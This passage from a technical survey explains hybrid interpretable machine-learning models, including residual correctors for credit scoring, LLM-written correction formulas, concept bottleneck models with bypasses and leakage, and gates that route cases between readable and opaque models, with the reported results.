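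The number of signals can also overstate the number of useful dimensions. The network supplied 4,096 signals, but many of them moved together, and two standard tests suggested that only 13 or 45 independent directions mattered. If the cases were spread evenly through a 45-dimensional ball, the theorem would guarantee a better than 99.99% chance of separating a new error from 114,000 normal cases. In a 13-dimensional ball, the guaranteed chance would fall to about 54%.

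Clusters cause a further problem. Suppose a detector mistakes coat stands for people, and its internal signals for coat stands fall within a dense group of signals for people standing still. A boundary that cuts off one coat stand may then cut off many people too. Gorban and colleagues had already relaxed the assumption that data are evenly distributed, but they still required that no very small region contain a large share of the cases. The 2021 paper drops that requirement, proves new theorems for data with many clusters, and proposes sets of correctors for such data.

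It is also unclear what these rules mean, even though they are simple. A corrector for the pedestrian network is a weighted sum of internal signals, and nobody knows what most of those signals represent. In Lipton's terms, the rule is simulatable but not decomposable. Interpretability wasn't the goal, and Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin write that most customers don't care about gaining knowledge. They add that these customers want minimal human participation in the proposed networks of AI systems.

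### Formulas for a lender's hard cases

Two systems from 2026 write their corrections in terms of named columns in a table, which makes them much easier to read. Dai, Han and colleagues (2026), in *NSR-Boost*, describe one that the Chinese financial company Qfin Holdings uses on its credit models. Most of the researchers work for Qfin. The company's existing models are boosted trees with hundreds of inputs, and replacing them would mean rebuilding the systems around them. NSR-Boost leaves them unchanged:

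1. It computes the old model's residuals and fits a shallow decision tree to their size. Leaves with a lot of error become "hard regions", each with a description such as "age over 50".
2. For each region, it gives a language model the description, statistics about the variables and examples of wrong predictions. The language model writes a short function in Python to correct them.
3. A numerical search sets the constants in the function.
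4. The language model revises the function over several rounds, and the program keeps a revision if the ranking of cases improves or, in early rounds, gets only slightly worse.
5. A small XGBoost model, the aggregator, combines the old score with the functions' outputs.

The language model isn't needed after training, so a prediction takes less than a millisecond.

Dai and colleagues print a function for a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. It applies only to people aged 34.3 or younger who also meet conditions on their bank account and the length of the loan. For them, the correction to the old score is

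0.2 × σ(12 × [ln(duration) − ln(amount)] × exp(−1.09 × (age − 25.1)²))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a 28-year-old, the term with age is about 0.0001, so the correction is 0.1 whatever the loan. For a 25-year-old it is 0.99, and the correction can be anywhere from about 0 to 0.2 depending on the loan's duration and amount. In other words, within this region the terms of the loan matter only for people within a year or two of 25.

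Dai and colleagues interpret this as a window in which young applicants with good repayment prospects deserve a higher score. It could just as well be an accident of a small dataset. But a credit officer can see the rule and delete it if they object to it, which nobody could do with a pattern spread over hundreds of trees.

The final prediction is less readable than the functions because the aggregator is itself an opaque model and takes all the original inputs. Dai and colleagues argue that it works mainly as a router. In their analysis, most original inputs had no effect on it, and the most important signals were the old score and its combinations with the functions' outputs, though age on its own ranked third. When they withheld the original inputs from the aggregator on the loan data, accuracy fell from 81.5% to 78.3%, which removed half of the improvement over the old model's 75.1%.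 A person who reads only the functions will therefore miss part of the correction. The aggregator can also change predictions outside the hard regions, where the functions do not change the old score.

Qfin ran the old and new models side by side on millions of real users. In one customer group, the share of bad loans among those ranked best fell from 3.04% to 2.86%, and in another from 2.96% to 2.81%. In a third group, made up of high-value customers, the new model's monthly AUC averaged 0.7464 over three months of live use, compared with 0.7420 for the old model, a gain of 0.004. The gain had been about 0.015 in the three months that supplied the training data, so most of it didn't carry over to new customers. The live comparison also didn't include a retrained version of the old model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the formulas and how much from newer data.

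### Why a good model leaves little to correct

The most informative result comes from a company dataset of about 500,000 cases, where the old model had an AUC of 0.689. Dai and colleagues tried several ways of correcting it and tested them on cases from a later period:

| Correction | Change in AUC |
|---|---|
| XGBoost trained on the residuals | −0.00102 |
| Automatic formula search, 20 minutes | −0.00178 |
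| Automatic formula search, 8.3 hours | 0 |
| NSR-Boost | +0.00041 |

The opaque correction made the model slightly worse, although the researchers had tuned it extensively, and NSR-Boost improved the model only very slightly. In another comparison on the same company's data, the opaque correction lowered AUC from 0.688 to 0.659, and NSR-Boost raised it to 0.694. Each method changed performance in the same direction in both comparisons, but the sizes of the changes differ so much that neither set of figures is a precise estimate.

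Dai and colleagues' explanation is that the old model was already strong, so its residuals contained "substantial random noise", which a flexible correction then learned as if it were a pattern. A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let p be a borrower's true probability of default, p̂ the model's estimate and y the outcome, which is 1 for default and 0 for repayment. The residual has two parts:

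y − p̂ = (p − p̂) + (y − p)

A correction can learn the model's own error, p − p̂, but not the chance variation in outcomes, y − p. The average squared residual is the sum of a learnable part, (p − p̂)², and a part due to chance, p(1 − p). If the true risk were 3% and the model estimated 3.5%, for example, the learnable part would be 0.000025 and the chance part 0.0291, more than a thousand times as large. It would take about 4,700 similar borrowers for the half-point difference to exceed twice its standard error. Improving the model shrinks the learnable part further but doesn't change the chance part.

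This also explains why opaque corrections did so much better with the credit scorecard, where the primary model was a plain logistic regression that had missed real patterns. On the six public datasets that Dai and colleagues used, the primary model was XGBoost. Training a second XGBoost on the residuals raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points on three datasets and lowered it on the other three. The largest drop was 2.7 points, on the dataset of 1,000 loan applicants.

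The explanation is plausible, but Dai and colleagues inferred the noise from the failed corrections rather than measuring it separately. Another possible cause is that they computed residuals on training data. If the old model had learned from the same rows, it would have fitted some of their noise, and its residuals there would differ from its errors on new cases.

Readability alone doesn't seem to protect a correction from noise. The automatic search also produced formulas, but after 20 minutes it had done more harm than XGBoost. After 8.3 hours, its formula just subtracted 0.01 from every score, which changes no rankings. NSR-Boost had the advantages of limited regions, performance checks and a language model that could use the meaning of the column names. The checks rejected many functions. Across four language models, about 27% to over 60% of the rejected functions ran correctly but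 didn't improve the ranking.

### Corrections with a written explanation

Rezaei and Krishnan (2026), in *From Residuals to Reasons*, go a step further and ask a language model to state in words what the primary model has missed. Their system, MARICL, works as follows:

1. It selects the 30% of training cases with the largest residuals.
2. A language model reads them and proposes a pattern. In data on protein production, for example, it proposed that two ingredients, NAD and spermidine, raise the yield more together than separately.
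3. The language model writes a sentence describing the pattern and a formula for it.
4. The program adds the formula's output to the primary model's predictions and finds the cases that are still badly wrong. The language model criticises its formula in light of them and revises it.
5. After up to ten rounds, the program keeps the version that did best on validation data.

MARICL normally makes two such corrections and controls their influence in three ways. It drops a correction whose average error is too large. It gives more weight to corrections that are accurate and whose hard training cases resemble the new case. Finally, a gate shrinks the total correction, especially when no accurate correction has similar training cases. On the protein data, the average correction was 0.145 for new cases close to the hard training cases and 0.028 for those farthest from them.

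These controls make the formula harder to interpret than it looks. For one reaction, the linear primary model predicted a yield of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the real yield was 0.72. With NAD at 0.8, spermidine at 0.7 and a third ingredient, folinic acid, at 0.3, the formula gives

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.28 + 0.19 = 0.47

The correction of 0.47 has a weight of only 0.28, and the other correction contributes almost nothing, so even without the final gate the prediction rises by only 0.13, from 0.58 to 0.71. Adding the full 0.47 would give an impossible yield of 1.05. A chemist who read the formula as the size of the effect would overestimate it more than threefold.

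The improvements support the idea that a strong primary model leaves less to correct. These figures are R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains:

| Dataset | Linear model | With MARICL | XGBoost | With MARICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein production | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Enzyme activity | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
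| California house prices | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

On every dataset, the weaker primary model gained more. The diabetes data are a useful check because XGBoost was the weaker model there. Across eight real datasets, MARICL outperformed the best competing method on five and did worse than TabPFN on three. None of the five leads was statistically significant after Rezaei and Krishnan adjusted for the number of comparisons.

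### Testing whether the explanations are true

A formula may improve predictions even if the explanation given for it is false. Rezaei and Krishnan tested for this more thoroughly than is usual for explanations of this kind.

The first test of MARICL used an invented dataset with known rules and uninformative column names, so that the language model couldn't rely on memory. The outcome depended on the product of two variables, on the square of a third and, more simply, on two others, while a sixth had no effect. MARICL raised R² from 0.37 to 0.91, compared with 0.79 for XGBoost. In this task and a matching classification task, all eight corrections contained both nonlinear patterns, and none used the irrelevant variable. But each task was run only twice.

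They also shuffled the outcomes in the protein data to remove any real pattern. MARICL's predictions stayed at chance level, but eight of the ten corrections still passed the filter for large errors, so the filter is too weak to tell a real pattern from an invented one. Adding an instruction that allowed the language model to report no structure worked better. The model did so in four of five runs on shuffled data and in none on real data.

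The most worrying test swapped the column names, so the language model might receive the values for folinic acid under the name "NAD". MARICL still improved on the linear model, raising R² from 0.41 to 0.49, but in three of five runs it gave a biochemical explanation that was wrong for the real ingredients. One run produced the same explanation about NAD and spermidine as the ordinary system, although neither column contained the ingredient it was named after. With neutral names such as "feat_0", R² was 0.57, so misleading names gave worse predictions than neutral ones.

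The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness applies here too. The formula is faithful to the correction because the program runs it, but the accompanying sentence can be false even if the correction improves predictions. In a larger test of 100 corrections produced with swapped variable names, two people without expertise in the subject flagged 80 as inconsistent with the real variables, and three language models flagged between 55 and 69. Such checks are possible only when someone knows the true names.

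Rezaei and Krishnan took formulas from one batch of protein experiments and applied them unchanged to others. In batches with the same experimental recipe, the formulas improved predictions in 95% of comparisons. In batches with a different recipe, they improved only 3%, compared with 17% for EBMs trained on the same residuals. The formulas therefore describe the primary model's errors under particular conditions, and an organisation that changes those conditions would have to check its corrections again.

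The 95% is also a favourable figure because it includes only formulas that had already worked on their own batch, and averages their predictions with the primary model's. Without that selection, the figure falls to 71%. For selected formulas used one at a time without the primary model, it is 52%.

### What stays hidden

A readable correction is most useful for showing where the primary model fails. Qfin's staff can learn from the hard regions which customers the old model misjudges, and they can check whether a proposed fix makes sense. For applicants in those regions, NSR-Boost explains only the adjustment to the score, as in the rent example. Everyone else gets a score from boosted trees with hundreds of inputs, which NSR-Boost doesn't explain.

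The invented dataset in Rezaei and Krishnan's test shows how easily someone reading the corrections could misjudge which variables matter. Two of its variables affected the outcome linearly. The linear primary model had already captured them, so the corrections rightly left them out, and a reader could still find them in the primary model's coefficients. If the primary model had been XGBoost, it might have captured them too, but a reader of the corrections would have had no sign that they mattered.

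## Image classifiers that reason through named concepts, and the bypass that restores accuracy

The formulas that corrected credit scores and protein yields used named columns of data, but a photograph has only pixels. A concept bottleneck model therefore first uses a neural network to turn the pixels into scores for named properties, or concepts, such as "striped chest". A simpler model then predicts the label from those scores alone.

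Researchers built image classifiers like this in 2009, but networks that went straight from pixels to label soon outperformed them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the design with a simple way to convert an ordinary network: give one layer as many units as there are concepts, and train each unit to match one concept. The training images need a true label y and a true value c_j for each concept j. If ĉ_j is the network's score for that concept and g is the model that turns scores into a label, joint training minimises the sum of two losses:

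L_label(g(ĉ), y) + λ · Σ_j L_concept(ĉ_j, c_j)

The first loss penalises wrong labels and the second penalises wrong concepts. If λ is small, the network can distort the concepts to improve the labels. Koh and colleagues also trained the concept network separately, before g. They trained g on the predicted concepts in their sequential version and on the true concepts in their independent version.

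They used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts, and 36,369 knee X-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis from ten concepts such as bone spurs. The knee column shows the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Model | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong concepts | Knees: error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
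| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on the knee X-rays, probably because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. On the bird images, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 points with joint training and by more than six with the other methods.

### Correcting one concept

A person can overrule a concept score and see how the label changes. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) built a model that uses six concepts to distinguish Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. In their illustration, the model misses a striped chest and predicts the wrong species. Switching the striped-chest concept on corrects the label.

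Here is an invented version with three of the concepts. The bird is a Savannah sparrow, and a total above zero means "Savannah":

| | Weight | Score | Contribution | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Striped chest | +3.0 | 0.1 | +0.3 | +3.0 |
| White throat | +1.0 | 0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | −2.0 | 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| **Total** | | | **−0.6** | **+2.1** |
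| Probability of Savannah | | | 35% | 89% |

The person making the correction doesn't have to know the species, only to notice the stripes.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true values in the data. Correcting two concepts per knee reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But corrections slightly increased the error of a joint model trained with a very small λ, because its scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

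Real people gain less than these simulations suggest. Bogani and colleagues asked 363 participants to classify emails as legitimate or fraudulent, with help from a model that was right on 80% of the emails. Participants were right 76% of the time without help, 81% when they saw the model's label, and 83% when they also saw its concepts, whether or not they could edit them. The three kinds of help did not differ significantly. On emails the model got wrong, participants who saw the concepts but couldn't edit them did better than those who saw only the label (68% against 55%). From this study and one on sparrows with 342 people, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise, and people actively edit them.

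### When the list leaves something out

If two species have the same value for every concept on the list, a strict bottleneck model can't tell them apart, however different they look. Researchers call such a list incomplete. To measure the effect, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, shortened the lists for two datasets, the second of which has photographs of 50 kinds of animal.

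| Accuracy | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Linear model given the true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

The bottleneck roughly matched the ordinary network when it used the full concept lists. With nine animal concepts, it fell 24 points behind, and even a linear model given perfect concept scores would have been 16 points behind.

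For the birds, by contrast, the true values of 22 concepts would give 84.9% accuracy, so most of the bottleneck's errors come from misread concepts. A long list probably protects against such mistakes, because the other concepts can outweigh a wrong one. Small differences between the columns call for caution, though, because the ordinary network's accuracy also differed by almost four points between the two bird columns, even though it uses no concepts.

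### What a concept score can hide

A concept score between 0 and 1 can carry more information than whether the concept is present. Suppose four sparrow species are equally common, two with striped chests and two without. Knowing whether the chest is striped narrows the choice from four species to two. But a network could give the four species scores of 0.97, 0.91, 0.09 and 0.03 for "striped chest". Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept looks perfectly accurate, yet the label model can identify the exact species from the score alone.

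This is leakage: the score carries information that its name doesn't convey. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures it with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

leakage of concept j = I(ĉ_j; y) − I(c_j; y)

In the example, the score provides two bits of information about the species and the true concept provides one, so the leakage is one bit. A score can also leak information about other concepts. With real images, researchers have to estimate these quantities by training more models. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that the stability of their measure depended on the kind of model they used for these estimates.

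The concept loss permits leakage because it rewards a score for containing the concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes a sufficient representation, which keeps all the information about a concept, from a minimal one, which keeps nothing else. The concept loss encourages only sufficiency. Joint training further encourages leakage because the label loss also shapes the scores, and this may explain part of the joint model's advantage on the bird images.

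Rounding every score to 0 or 1 prevents this form of leakage. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) reports that rounding substantially lowered a plain bottleneck's accuracy on the birds. Some of that loss may be unrelated to leakage, because rounding also discards real uncertainty, such as a score of 0.5 when a branch hides half the chest.

Another weakness of the bird data is that Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept values, even for body parts that a particular photograph doesn't show. A network can match these labels by recognising the species first and then producing its usual attributes, in which case the concepts don't explain how it identified the species. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment with a consistent result. When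 researchers masked the part of an image that showed a concept, models still predicted the concept.

### Adding a bypass to a finished network

Most image datasets have no concept labels at all. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to add concepts to a network that someone has already trained:

1. Record the network's internal representation z(x), a list of numbers that it computes from each image before choosing a label.
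2. For each concept, collect 50 images that show it and 50 that don't, possibly from another dataset, and find a linear boundary between their representations. An image's concept score depends on how far z(x) lies in the direction perpendicular to that boundary.
3. Train a sparse linear model g to predict the label from the concept scores.
4. For the hybrid version, freeze everything so far and train another linear model, r, that reads z(x) directly and supplies what the concepts miss.

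The hybrid's output is a sum of the same form as in the rent example:

f(x) = g(ĉ(x)) + r(z(x))

The second term is a bypass, also called a side channel, because information reaches the label through it without passing through the concepts. These are some of the original results, on networks that are now old:

| Dataset and measure | Original network | Concepts only | With bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
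| 100 kinds of object, accuracy | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| 10 kinds of object, accuracy | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| Birds, accuracy | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000), AUC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC), AUC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

On the hardest object task, the bypass recovered 16 of the 18 points of accuracy lost. A better list of concepts recovered some of that loss without a bypass. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues replaced their 170 concepts with 527 they had generated from text descriptions, the concepts-only model's accuracy rose from 52% to 60%.

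The recovery is less impressive than it looks. On both object tasks and on ISIC, the original classifier was itself a linear model of z(x), which we can write as Wz. The concept scores are also linear in z(x), so g's output has the form GCz, where C holds the concept directions and G the weights on them. (Constants don't affect the argument.) The bypass can then reproduce the original classifier exactly by learning

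r(z) = (W − GC)z

because GCz + (W − GC)z = Wz. This works for any C, including one made of meaningless directions. The hybrid's accuracy is therefore no evidence that its concepts matter.

Even without a bypass, a model can be accurate when its concepts are meaningless. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that random directions used in place of concepts will probably keep the classes separable if there are enough directions, with the number needed proportional to the length of z. This is possible for much the same reason that you can work out ten unknown numbers from ten different weighted sums of them.

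Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that their bypass changed predictions only when the concept model was wrong, and left confident predictions alone. They also warned that the bypass might dominate the prediction when the concepts were insufficient, which is when a developer would want to add it.

### Why the bypass doesn't make corrections more useful

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, later added the same kind of bypass to post-hoc models on four datasets, two of them chest X-rays. The bypass improved predictions slightly but didn't significantly change how much corrections helped. They had deliberately chosen datasets on which corrections to the plain post-hoc model worked poorly, so the result shows that the bypass didn't fix this problem, but not what it would do where corrections already worked well.

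The formula explains the result. Correcting a concept changes ĉ but not the image, so z(x) and r stay the same. In the sparrow example, correcting the chest raises the total by 2.7 with or without a bypass. If the bypass contributes −3.0, the correction raises the total from −3.6 to −0.9. The model still gives Le Conte's sparrow a probability of 71%, so the label doesn't change even though the person was right about the stripes.

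Koh and colleagues had warned in 2020 that a bypass might also respond to the concept someone is trying to correct. If r had also used the missing stripes as evidence for Le Conte's sparrow, the correction would remove that mistake from g but leave it in r.

Laguna and colleagues propose an alternative without a bottleneck. They edit z(x) until a separate model predicts the corrected concepts from it, and they retrain the final layers to respond to such edits. On one set of chest X-rays, the retrained network had an AUC of 0.808 before any corrections, against 0.765 for a concept bottleneck, and corrections improved it more. This gives a doctor more control over the prediction, but predictions made without corrections still come from an opaque network.

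### Measuring how much the label depends on the bypass

The prediction people use may hardly depend on the concepts, even though, as defenders of the bypass can point out, the concept part remains readable and an operator can switch r off at any time. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives an extreme example, in which the bypass is a single unit that already contains the answer and a linear layer copies it to the output. Reading that layer reveals only that the model copied an unexplained number.

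Debot and Marra therefore measure reliance on the bypass directly. They run a model twice on each image, once normally and once with the bypass set to a value that doesn't depend on the image. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images whose label stays the same:

SIS = P[label with the bypass = label without it]

Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient without the bypass. Debot and Marra then added a penalty to the training loss for any difference between the two runs. For a model that predicts whether a face in a photograph is young, the penalty lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%, and it shifted many of the largest weights from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. The penalty also made models respond more to corrections.

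However, the score needs a baseline, because if a model labels 90% of faces "young", a concept part that always outputs "young" scores 0.9 without using any concepts. A high score is therefore informative only alongside the model's accuracy with the bypass switched off.

The experiments also showed a conflict between two kinds of readability. The machine described earlier breaks down when exactly one of two switches is on. A linear model can't express that rule, even with both switches on its list of concepts, but a bypass can supply the missing combinations. Debot and Marra found the same problem in a task that required adding two handwritten digits. Models with a linear final step could be accurate or independent of the bypass, but not both. Using a neural network as the final step made both possible, but nobody can follow how such a network gets from the concepts to the label. Requiring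 a simple final step can therefore make a model rely more on the bypass.

### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. Concept lists are almost always incomplete in practice, so an accurate model must get some information from elsewhere. What matters, on this view, is that the model still responds properly to corrections. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an intervention loss, the label loss that remains when every concept has its true value:

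L_int = average of L_label(g(c, z), y)

Here g takes the concepts and the unnamed units z together, instead of adding two separate outputs.

The main test used the birds with 22 concepts and a bypass of 500 unnamed units. This hybrid reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a strict bottleneck, and predicted the concepts about equally well. Corrections helped it more than they helped the strict model. Espinosa Zarlenga also found that the two models shared, on average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without the intervention loss shared only 2.0 with the strict model.

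This is good evidence that the hybrid uses the named concepts sensibly, but weaker evidence that they determine the label, because the comparison leaves out hundreds of smaller weights. Five weights of 1.0 add up to 5, while 500 weights of 0.05 add up to 25 if their contributions all have the same sign. Accuracy also rose by 26 points even though the concept scores were no better than the strict model's, so the unnamed units probably made the difference between a wrong answer and a right one for perhaps a quarter of the photographs. Switching those units off, as Debot and Marra do, would measure their effect directly.

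Espinosa Zarlenga replies to such worries that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model with the same short list of concepts can't explain any more and is much less accurate. This is persuasive for someone who wants help identifying birds, but less so for a patient who wants to know why a model called a lesion malignant, since the concepts shown might not include the reason.

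### Corrections that make predictions worse

The intervention loss covers only the case in which someone has corrected every concept, but a doctor or birdwatcher would usually correct only a few. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm however close a model comes to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for harmless leakage. Roughly, the conditions are that the bypass holds everything the concepts miss and that information about each concept stays in that concept's score.

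Correcting a concept to its true value can make the label prediction worse. Suppose the concept network usually gets "striped chest" wrong in backlit photographs, and the bypass carries a signal for backlighting. The label model can learn to reverse the chest score whenever that signal is present. If a person then enters the correct value, the label model reverses that too.

Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average label loss. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. Less complete lists tended to produce more harm.

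Their remedy is a further penalty. During training, the program picks a random set of concepts S that are already correct and one more concept i to correct, and penalises any increase in the label loss:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after correcting S and i − loss after correcting S)

This penalty can change the bypass and the label model but not the concept scores. Adding it reduced the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%. A stage counts as harmful even if the loss rises only slightly. At the worst stage, the loss rose by an average of 0.0054 without the penalty and 0.0004 with it. Most people making corrections would never notice either increase, although a few images could still have large errors.

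Marcou and colleagues address the problem from the other side, by letting the bypass change when someone corrects a concept. Their model estimates how strongly each unnamed unit varies with each concept for a given image. With one concept and one unit, the update is

change in the unit = (covariance / variance of the concept) × change in the concept

If the covariance is 0.5 and the variance is 1, raising the concept's internal score by 2 raises the unit by 1. With the short lists from the earlier table and 20 unnamed units, this model classified 68.2% of the birds and 91.8% of the animals correctly, compared with 47.9% and 68.2% for the strict bottleneck. After someone corrects all 22 bird concepts, its accuracy passes 90%. A linear model given only the true concepts reaches 84.9%, so the corrected concepts and the bypass must both contribute.

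The updating alone doesn't seem to be enough. Marcou and colleagues also trained a version with 500 unnamed units and no intervention loss, and correcting its concepts left its accuracy almost unchanged. With the intervention loss, the large bypass responded to corrections about as well as the small one. The unnamed units remain unexplained in both, though Marcou and colleagues suggest that the units' links to known concepts could help people work out what they represent.

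## Sending each case to a readable model or an opaque one

Instead of adding their outputs, a readable model and an opaque one can divide the cases between them. A gate looks at each case and sends it to one of the two, which then makes the whole prediction. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, write the design as

f(x) = h_s(x) if x is in Ω, and h_c(x) otherwise

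Here h_s is the simple model, h_c is the complex one, and Ω is the region of cases the gate sends to the simple model. Coverage is the share of cases in Ω. At 0% coverage the system is the opaque model alone, and at 100% it is fully readable.

A list of rules can be the gate and the readable model at once. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, give an example trained on the COMPAS data, which predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years:

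- No prior crimes and aged 30 or over: predict no.
- More than five prior crimes and aged 24 to 30: predict yes.
- One to three prior crimes and aged 30 or over: predict no.
- Anyone else: use the prediction of a random forest.

A 35-year-old with two prior crimes gets a complete explanation, because everyone who fits the third rule gets the same prediction, but a 22-year-old with two prior crimes learns only that no rule applied. A scorecard with an opaque correction can't guarantee a complete explanation, since two applicants with identical points may receive different corrections.

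### The curve of accuracy against coverage

In this invented example, a short decision tree sorts cases into four leaves, and a developer compares its errors in each leaf with those of an opaque model:

| Leaf | Share of cases | Tree's errors | Opaque model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 4% | 4% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 8% |
| C | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| D | 10% | 40% | 20% |

The developer gives leaves to the tree one at a time, starting where the tree loses least:

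| Leaves the tree handles | Coverage | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91.0% |
| A | 40% | 91.0% |
| A and B | 70% | 90.4% |
| A, B and C | 90% | 88.4% |
| All | 100% | 86.4% |

The curve is flat at first and then falls more and more steeply. Choosing cases at random would give 87.8% accuracy at 70% coverage, so the gate's selection adds 2.6 percentage points.

The developer can pick a point on the curve by setting a penalty for each case sent to the opaque model. A leaf's cases go to the opaque model only if that model's error rate on them, plus the penalty, is below the leaf's error rate. With a penalty of five points, the cases in C and D go to the opaque model. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) applied this rule to ordinary trees that had already been trained. Averaged over 15 datasets, accuracy was 85.4% when the tree handled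 at least a quarter of cases, 85.1% when it handled at least half and 83.9% when it handled at least three quarters.

They also tried two methods that take the opaque model into account while growing the tree, but neither did consistently better. A theorem partly explains why. If the opaque model is equally accurate everywhere and the ordinary tree is the best possible without a gate, a different tree could lower the error by at most R(1 − 2R), where R is the ordinary tree's error. For R = 10%, the limit is 8 points. This limit is loose, since the methods' average scores on real data differed by only 0.6 points.

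A hybrid might even be more accurate than the opaque model alone. Ferry and colleagues imagine a map of 36 squares that a complex model can colour black or white in 2^36 ways. If a simple model colours the middle 16 squares as four blocks, only 2^24 colourings remain, so the hybrid has fewer ways to fit chance patterns. From this they derive an upper limit on the probability of a large error. The limit is lowest at some intermediate coverage, which they call a "sweet spot".

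The limit assumes that some hybrid makes no errors. It also exceeds 1 at 0% coverage, where the hybrid is an ordinary opaque model for which a much better guarantee is known, so the formula itself may produce part of the dip. Ferry and colleagues advise practitioners to treat the exact values cautiously and to try several levels of coverage.

### Route, interpret and repeat

For images, the readable models can work from named concepts. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, start from a trained image network and split off readable parts:

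1. They train a model to predict named concepts from the network's internal representation.
2. **Route:** a selector reads an image's concept scores and estimates the probability that a readable "expert" should handle it.
3. **Interpret:** the expert learns to imitate the network on the selected images and expresses its predictions as logical rules about concepts.
4. **Repeat:** they subtract the expert's output from the network's and retrain the network's last layers to predict this residual, concentrating on the images the selector turned away. The result is the network for the next round.
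5. They stop when the experts cover at least 90% of images or the remaining network's accuracy falls below 70%.

In round three, an image counts towards the expert's training in proportion to π₃(1 − π₁)(1 − π₂), where each π is the probability that a round's selector sends the image to that round's expert. If π₁, π₂ and π₃ are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the weight is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Later experts therefore specialise in the images earlier ones left over. For malignant skin lesions, one expert's rules used a blue-whitish veil and signs of regression, while another's used irregular streaks and dots.

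The method used three to six experts per network. The figures for birds and animals are accuracy, and the medical ones are AUC:

| Dataset and network | Original network | Experts, on the cases they cover | Coverage | Experts plus final network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet | 0.88 | 0.86 | 90% | 0.84 |
| Birds, vision transformer | 0.92 | 0.91 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Animals, ResNet | 0.89 | 0.87 | 91% | 0.86 |
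| Animals, vision transformer | 0.99 | 0.97 | 94% | 0.94 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 94% | 0.82 |
| Fluid on chest X-rays | 0.91 | 0.87 | 98% | 0.86 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the experts don't hurt performance, but the experts' scores leave out the hardest images. The complete system scored 0.02 to 0.05 below the original network. It also did slightly worse than a concept model with a bypass, because the system's final network never receives the images that an expert gets wrong, so it can't correct those errors.

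The images left unexplained were hard for every model. On the birds with ResNet, the experts covered 90% of the images and classified 86% of those correctly. The whole system was right on 84% of all images, so the final network must have been right on only about two thirds of the remaining 10%. The original network also classified these images poorly.

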